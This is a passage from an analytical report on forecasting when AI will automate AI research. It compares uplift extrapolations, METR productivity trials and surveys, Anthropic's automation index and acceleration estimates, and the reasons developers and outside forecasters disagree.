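The simplest version extrapolates the gain over working without AI, which is uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2x, the gain doubles every five months, and uplift will be 20x when the Automated Coder arrives.

The gain therefore has to double about 4.2 times (log2(19)) to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. Uplift would rise from 2x to 3x, 5x, 9x and 17x at five-month intervals and reach 20x in about May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

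| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| The Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| The Automated Coder needs 100x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

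Raising the required speed-up from 20x to 100x delays the Automated Coder by a year. With time horizons, Kokotajlo's requirement of one year and Eli Lifland's of 125 years give dates 28 months apart if the horizon doubles every four months. If present uplift is only 1.2x, the Automated Coder also arrives a year later.

The 20x figure comes from a model, since nobody has observed an Automated Coder. The project's full model gives 32x in the median case. Kokotajlo chose a lower number because the model doesn't account for the fact that companies can also use AI for coding tasks it does less efficiently than people.

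One reader of the forecast asked how any speed-up could show that a company would be willing to fire its programmers. At 20x, people still spend 5% of the original time on each piece of work. If AI can't do that 5% at all, a company that fired its programmers might finish nothing. The full model avoids this outcome by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task, because the forecasters find it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important ones. The link between a 20x speed-up and replacement depends on this assumption, which may be right.

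### Revenue, and why three methods agree

The project's third method relates the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters used judgement to allow for such factors. For example, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they used median growth rates of five- to sevenfold because they expected a slowdown.

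All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates first. But the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift estimates.

The agreement shows that each forecaster's beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other, but it is much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. Someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 will probably also expect it to come with the revenue and uplift that seem plausible for 2028. The three methods also share one model of how computing power, staff and AI's own contribution to research will grow, so an error in that model would move all three dates together.

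### What happened when METR ran trials

A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

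The developers believed instead that AI had saved them about a fifth of their time. On average, they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

The result describes the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. It also can't serve as a starting point for the three-number forecast. Taking 19% longer means an uplift of 0.84x, so the gain is negative, and doubling a negative gain never brings it to 19. The method works only once AI starts to help, and small gains near that point are hard to measure.

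METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced task times by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, or speed-ups of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04x comes from these figures.

By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

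Leaving out a few tasks like this can hide most of the uplift. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI doesn't help and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Over all 11 tasks, AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, an uplift of 1.8x. If the developer withholds the long task from a trial, the trial will show no uplift.

METR therefore thinks its second estimate is probably too low and calls it only very weak evidence of how much AI helps. Its progress report says recent models speed developers up materially but describes this kind of trial as "now unreliable". *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analysed the data and found a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, compared with 6% overall. No re-analysis can measure the effect on tasks that developers never submitted.

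The trial is also out of date as an estimate of present uplift. If uplift was 1.2x in November 2025 and the gain over 1x doubled every five months, uplift would have reached 1.7x by August 2026. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated the same figure for AI research labour as a whole, and Kokotajlo considered that estimate when he settled on 2x for coding. The 1.2x row in the table above is therefore pessimistic, because it assumes no improvement since the trial.

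### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they can include people who refuse to work without AI. Kokotajlo's growth rate relies partly on two surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain, meaning uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one roughly every two months.

The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth is slower.

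The two surveys covered different groups. The 1.25x is a median from people selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 4x is from a poll of 130 employees across the research teams. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the 4x as a median, while the AI Futures Project calls it a geometric mean. Heavy users tend to report larger gains, so the difference in groups may have made growth look slower than it was. Different questions or a change in mood at the company could have made it look faster.

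The AI Futures Project argues that if employees always exaggerate by about the same amount, the growth rate should still be roughly right. But when uplift is close to 1x, errors in estimating it greatly change the gain above 1x. That gain doubled about every six weeks if the true starting value was 1.1x, but every 2.7 months if it was 1.5x. Such errors can be large. In METR's first trial, developers believed they had saved a fifth of their time, which amounts to an uplift of 1.25x, the same as in Anthropic's first survey, but they had actually become slower.

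METR (2026) ran a larger survey, of 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026. The workers' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also checked the public work of two people who reported gains of tenfold or more, and was confident that both had overstated them.

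Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. By these estimates, the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months over the past year, but would take about 20 months to double again. Kokotajlo's method gives an Automated Coder in early 2029 if the doubling time is seven months, and in late 2033 if it is 20 months. Most respondents don't work at leading AI companies, and few people are good at forecasting their own productivity, but the survey shows how much the date depends on whom forecasters ask.

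### Faster at what?

Speed-up differs from the gain in value because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Under simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the other two.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and writing code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, and the engineer still splits the day equally.

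- The old day's work was four documents and 0.8 of a code change. With AI it takes 4.8 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.7x.
- The new day's work is four documents and four code changes. Without AI it would take 24 hours, an uplift of 3x.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises 2.2 times.

All three numbers describe the same engineer using the same AI. If a forecaster entered 3x instead of 1.7x as the present uplift, Kokotajlo's method would give a date eight months earlier.

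METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, reducing one class of errors a thousandfold. But Anthropic presents them as work that would not have happened otherwise, so counting them as four years of saved labour would exaggerate the uplift. Anthropic's 4x poll tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that employees would have worked on regardless. The company still expects the true figure was somewhat lower than 4x.

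Measuring finished work has the same problem. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimates for each contributor's working days.

In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of those days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours unassisted. A year later the share was 8%. The first figure is only two days out of 101, but the rise doesn't depend on it, since the share was about 1% in each of the next two quarters and 5% in early 2026.

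Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. The three models ranked the changes similarly, but for a typical change the highest estimate of its size was 2.5 times the lowest. The study is good evidence that very productive days became more common in 2026. It doesn't give an average uplift, and on 75% of days in the latest quarter, the work would have taken less than 12 hours without AI.

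### How much of the work does Claude lead?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead estimates how much of the company's research is done by AI. Its prototype R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

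According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI judge AI-generated work is a risk and that no standard method exists.

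A 26% share doesn't mean that Claude could replace 26% of Anthropic's researchers. The tasks it leads may be spread across everybody's job, and each still has a human supervisor. The share can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. For example, if a team does the same 74 tasks as before and Claude leads 26 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, Claude leads 26% of the work.

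The share also doesn't convert into uplift. If the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, people would be about 1.35 times as fast. But supervision takes time, and AI also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead. The rapid rise since February is also hard to extrapolate, because a small improvement can move many similar tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once.

The index is more useful for showing that full automation hasn't happened. Fully automating an entry-level job would require AL5 for nearly all of its tasks, and in August no measured area had reached that point. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index, which would make it less dependent on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

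### Measuring the pace of progress

Anthropic's current threshold is based on how quickly AI improves, which evaluators can also measure directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did so with extensive access to the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

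This differs from uplift because, as *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* points out, labour is only one input to research. If AI caused more than half of a doubling in the pace of progress, it alone made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. The uplift for researchers was probably larger, which makes Kokotajlo's 2x for coding look modest.

Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but the evidence is less decisive than that. The interval reaches well below a doubling, and METR did not use the 2018 to 2024 baseline in Anthropic's definition. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Still, no evaluator has come this close, based on a time horizon, to saying that a company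 has reached a research threshold.

### Which problems a change of yardstick solves

Measures of uplift and the pace of progress avoid the time horizon's two worst problems. First, some thresholds are already defined as a tenfold speed-up or a doubled pace, so nobody has to guess whether a horizon of a month or a century on tidy tasks is enough. Second, the figures come from real projects, which involve unclear goals, existing code and time spent on checking, and they have no 30-hour ceiling.

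Speed-up measurements depend on knowing how people would have worked without AI. This gets harder to know as AI improves, because fewer people agree to work without it and fewer remember how long things used to take. Outsiders can test a released model's time horizon, but they need a company's permission to study its staff. METR's suite also uses the same tasks for every model, whereas a company's projects, staff and survey questions change from year to year.

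Neither kind of measure shows whether AI can replace an entry-level researcher, because speed-up and replacement can happen separately. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of automation and argue that no single one is enough. Two of them, how researchers divide their time and how many researchers a company employs, are more direct evidence of replacement than speed-up is. If junior researchers went from doing research to almost entirely checking it, and the company then stopped needing the checks, that would be evidence that AI could do their job.

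## Why do developers and outside forecasters read the same trend differently?

AI companies and outside forecasters use the same METR measurements, but their forecasts for when AI can take over research, or professional work in general, range from 2027 to 2050. Some of that spread comes from forecasting different milestones. Much of the rest comes from assumptions that METR's data can't confirm or rule out, and from evidence that only the companies have.

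### What the companies expect

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that if horizons kept doubling every four months, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. This is a modest extrapolation. At that rate, the 50% horizon reaches two working weeks (80 hours) in January 2027 if we start from Claude Opus 4.6, and the 80% horizon reaches the same length in about December 2027 if we start from Claude Mythos Preview.

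Anthropic describes three possible futures without concluding that AI will replace its researchers that year. Progress may stall, AI may do most of the development while people choose the direction and judge the results, or AI may build its own successors without people. The company considers a stall unlikely and thinks its evidence points to the second future.

Anthropic separates long tasks from full automation mainly because Claude is still weak at choosing goals. To test its judgement, the company took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in 127 moments where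 the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models can often improve on a researcher's bad decisions, which makes them useful as assistants, but to replace researchers they would also have to match the good decisions.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

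In its later report, OpenAI wrote that "humans are still central to AI development". Its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, so the intern claim is plausible only if people direct and correct much of the work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments and that their seemingly finished work can need substantial correction.

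### What outside forecasters expect

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He gives a 30% chance of reaching "parity", the point at which a company would rather fire everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. He puts full automation, where firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%, at about 26%.

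Greenblatt's median date for parity is early 2031, and Ajeya Cotra's median for a similar milestone is early 2030. Greenblatt thought that by the end of 2026, agents would already have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expects research to take longer because it uses expensive experiments. To use them more efficiently than top experts, an AI would need research taste at least as good as theirs, which he considers at least several years away at the current rate.

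The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions), got much later dates for a broader milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put general AI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. General AI was defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI could automate research at Anthropic years before it met this definition.

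According to the newspaper Expansión, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra amounts to general AI. His objection concerns general ability, so it doesn't directly contradict forecasts about automating AI research. Ramez Naam disputes such forecasts directly, because on OpenAI's own research tasks he found much slower progress at 80% success than METR's trend predicts.

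### The forecasts that changed in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts much earlier. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese article on the change, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index that combines many tests. From October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

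METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so by this guess AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario.

All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

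The evidence for such a large change is fragile. With the same 80% share, METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.08, while its highest implies a factor of 2.5. Most of the tests in the index have clear goals and verifiable results, so the index may overstate progress on messier work, as METR's time horizons may. METR found reason to rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the public version of the report omits the evidence.

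The companies' own statements may be changing too. *2027*, a post on therandomarchivist's personal blog, reports that OpenAI has classified a newer model, Astra 6.2, as High for AI self-improvement, a rating it had not given any model up to GPT-6 Astra. A personal blog is thin evidence for such an important claim. Even if the report is right, High describes a capable assistant for every researcher, not a replacement. The same blog quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI).

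### How many months each disagreement is worth

If horizons grow at a constant rate, the wait for a milestone is

months = d × log2(k × L / h)

Here d is the doubling time in months, h is the best current horizon at the chosen success rate, L is the horizon the milestone requires on real work, and k is the ratio of horizons on METR's tasks to horizons on real work. Two forecasters can agree on h and still disagree on d, L and k.

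The table shows how much the main disagreements move the date. Except where it says otherwise, horizons double every four months.

| Disagreement | Positions compared | Difference in date |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI research parity, or AI that beats top experts at everything (Greenblatt) | 21 to 42 months |
| Success rate | 50% or 80% | 10 to 13 months |
| Required length | One month or one year | 14 months |
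| Required length | One year or 125 years | 28 months |
| Realism | Horizons on real work 2 to 3 times shorter, or 14 times | 9 to 11 months |
| Doubling time | Four or seven months, with a one-year 80% horizon required | 28 months |
| Shape of growth | Constant, or each doubling 10% shorter, with a one-year 80% horizon required | 12 months |
| Shape of growth | The same, with 125 years required | 32 months |

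Greenblatt's median dates for the two milestones are about 42 months apart, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects a typical wait of only about 21 months for the second milestone. The figures differ because each step has some chance of taking very long, which pushes the later median back by more than the typical wait.

The differences also compound. Suppose two forecasters both start from Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The first thinks a one-month 50% horizon is enough, makes no correction for real work, and expects horizons to double every 89 days. The second requires a one-year 80% horizon, assumes horizons are 14 times shorter on real work, and expects them to double every seven months. The first would expect to reach the threshold in March 2027, and the second in January 2034.

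The first forecaster needs about 3.4 doublings and the second about 13.1. If horizons doubled every 89 days, the second forecaster's extra doublings would take 28 months. If all 13.1 doublings took seven months each instead, that would add another 54 months. The same slowdown would delay the first forecaster's date by only 14 months, because that forecast needs fewer doublings.

Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that people "disagree wildly on the level of capability needed" for an automated coder. He thinks forecasts will unavoidably depend on intuition until people agree on which trend to extrapolate and what its levels mean. His own intuition about the trend's shape has changed a lot, from a 45% probability of superexponential growth in the original AI 2027 forecast to about 90% now, though the 90% includes versions in which each doubling is only slightly easier than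 the last.

### An eight-hour horizon in 2026 or 2030?

One of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions can be compared directly with the trend. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview was at 3.1 hours in May 2026, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. If each doubling takes four months, the trend passes eight hours in October 2026, more than three years before the start of 2030.

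Slower growth explains little of this gap. With a seven-month doubling time, the trend still reaches eight hours by early March 2027. For it to reach eight hours in January 2030 instead, horizons would have to double every 32 months, far more slowly than in any period METR has measured.

Out-of-date information could explain more. In March 2025, the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes and METR's doubling time was seven months. Someone still relying on those figures would expect an eight-hour horizon in about February 2028. That would account for 16 months of the gap but leave almost two years unexplained.

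The experts may also have been thinking of real research. OpenAI's data imply an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on its own research tasks in October 2026. If that horizon doubled every eight months, it would reach eight hours in January 2030. The experts' answer would then be reasonable for real research, though far too late for test tasks.

The institute favours the simpler explanation that the experts were too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't settle how much benchmark progress carries over to research jobs.

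### A flatter curve can support both sides

The same result can also support opposite forecasts. Between March and October, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks grew much more than the 80% horizon, which flattened the success curve. Naam treats the slow growth at 80% as evidence against an approaching intelligence explosion.

Lifland expects the curve to flatten for a different reason. He thinks that as agents get better at planning and at catching their mistakes, they will improve most on long tasks, where those skills matter most. He expects the horizon to become infinite eventually, with the curve flattening along the way. He said on AXRP that the flattening was perhaps not happening yet in METR's data, but that he would expect to see it if his theory were right.

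Horizons also grow faster on a flatter curve, given the same improvement. On METR's curve, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the task length and β is the slope. If an improvement doubles the odds at every task length, every horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/β). That would double the horizons on the curve through OpenAI's March data, where β is about 1, and almost triple them on the October curve, where β is about 0.65.

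This would help only if agents improved on short tasks too. If they keep failing a fifth of 15-minute tasks, the 80% horizon stays at 15 minutes however well they do on longer ones. Failure rates on short research tasks would be better evidence than another long project that an agent completed half the time. The 80% horizon has hardly moved, so OpenAI's data so far fit Naam's reading at least as well as Lifland's.

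### Will faster research keep getting faster?

Forecasters also disagree about whether AI's contribution to research can sustain its own growth. Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, but easy improvements run out.

In the AI Futures Project's model, with computing power held fixed, each tenfold improvement in AI software multiplies the research effort AI can supply by 10^M, while the next tenfold improvement requires 10^R times as much accumulated research. The pace of improvement is therefore multiplied by 10^(M − R) with every tenfold gain. Progress runs twice as fast after each gain if M exceeds R by 0.3, and half as fast if M is 0.3 below R. In the second case, the feedback fades even though every new AI is a better researcher.

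Nobody has measured M directly. Lifland and his colleagues estimate it partly by surveying people about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than typical ones, and partly by looking at how quickly AI has gone from typical to expert level in other fields. They estimate R from the history of AI progress. Small errors in either estimate can turn a forecast of acceleration into a forecast of slowdown.

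Anthropic argues that AI could keep speeding up research even if it never develops good taste. It thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. But it has found that code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but the company redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't check one of the most important reasons to expect AI to keep speeding up research.

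### "Not reached" and "two years away"

A developer has to decide whether a particular model has reached a threshold, and wrongly deciding that it hasn't could leave a dangerous model poorly protected. A forecaster estimates when some future model will reach a milestone. If the date is wrong, the forecaster usually loses little more than reputation, though other people may have relied on the estimate.

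The two kinds of statement can both be true. In September 2026, OpenAI considered its best model below the High threshold and aimed to build an automated researcher within 18 months. A model with very little of the required ability can still be only a few doublings from having enough. For example, if AI makes researchers 25% faster and that gain doubles every five months, they will be working twice as fast as they would without AI in ten months.

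OpenAI also asked its researchers a question that resembles the forecasters' definitions. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents for that time. At the AI Futures Project's milestones, a company would give up everyone whose work the AI does. The survey suggests that coding agents were already worth a large part of a team in October, but not all of it. The comparison is rough, because giving up colleagues for three months is different from losing them permanently.

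Developers and forecasters disagree when an assessment of a model is also a claim about how soon a threshold will arrive. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a model that could replace all of them will follow Opus 5 by at most 17 months. Anthropic may have been right about Opus 5's ability, but reading "not close" as "several years away" contradicts the forecast.

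Developers and outside forecasters also disagree about how much AI is speeding up progress now, which a better forecast wouldn't settle. In July, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. METR's central estimates in November imply a factor of 1.7 from AI, also below two. But METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons were already growing faster than in most of the 2018 to 2024 period that Anthropic's definition uses. The current pace would look faster against those slower years, which supports Cotra's reading that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

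### Do incentives explain the difference?

A developer might avoid declaring that it has reached a threshold because that could require expensive precautions or delays. It might also exaggerate how close it is to the threshold to impress investors and customers. Almost any statement by a company could fit one of these opposing incentives, so a motive alone isn't enough evidence that an incentive influenced the statement.

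Some of Anthropic's choices fit the first incentive. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's new safety policy left it "significantly less constrained by its own rules". Chief science officer Jared Kaplan said it "wouldn’t actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors continued. Anthropic called the change a pragmatic response to politics and competition, and denied giving in to market pressure. Its redactions are harder to interpret, because a company may legitimately want to protect research secrets but may also want to hide bad news.

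Other choices went against Anthropic's commercial interests. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low, a change it discussed in its August 2026 risk report and attributed to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that chief executive Dario Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown in September, and that President Trump responded by dismissing fears about AI as "a hoax". Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. OpenAI has argued that AI companies should have to report signs that AI is accelerating their research.

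Estimates of how much AI speeds up progress are a better test of whether developers exaggerate. Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5, and a later one gave about 1.7. METR then estimated 1.9 after including newer internal models. Anthropic's figures were much closer to this estimate than the outsiders' expectations were, which suggests that the outsiders lacked information and that Anthropic wasn't exaggerating. The newer models are enough to explain why METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's.

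Forecasters have incentives too. The AI Futures Project became known for a scenario named after 2027, and it would gain if that year proved right. It published its November update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. But the project has also moved its dates later when progress was slower than it expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and judged the scenario's mid-2026 section less accurate than the section before it. The project would have had little reason to publish that assessment if it only wanted to defend 2027.
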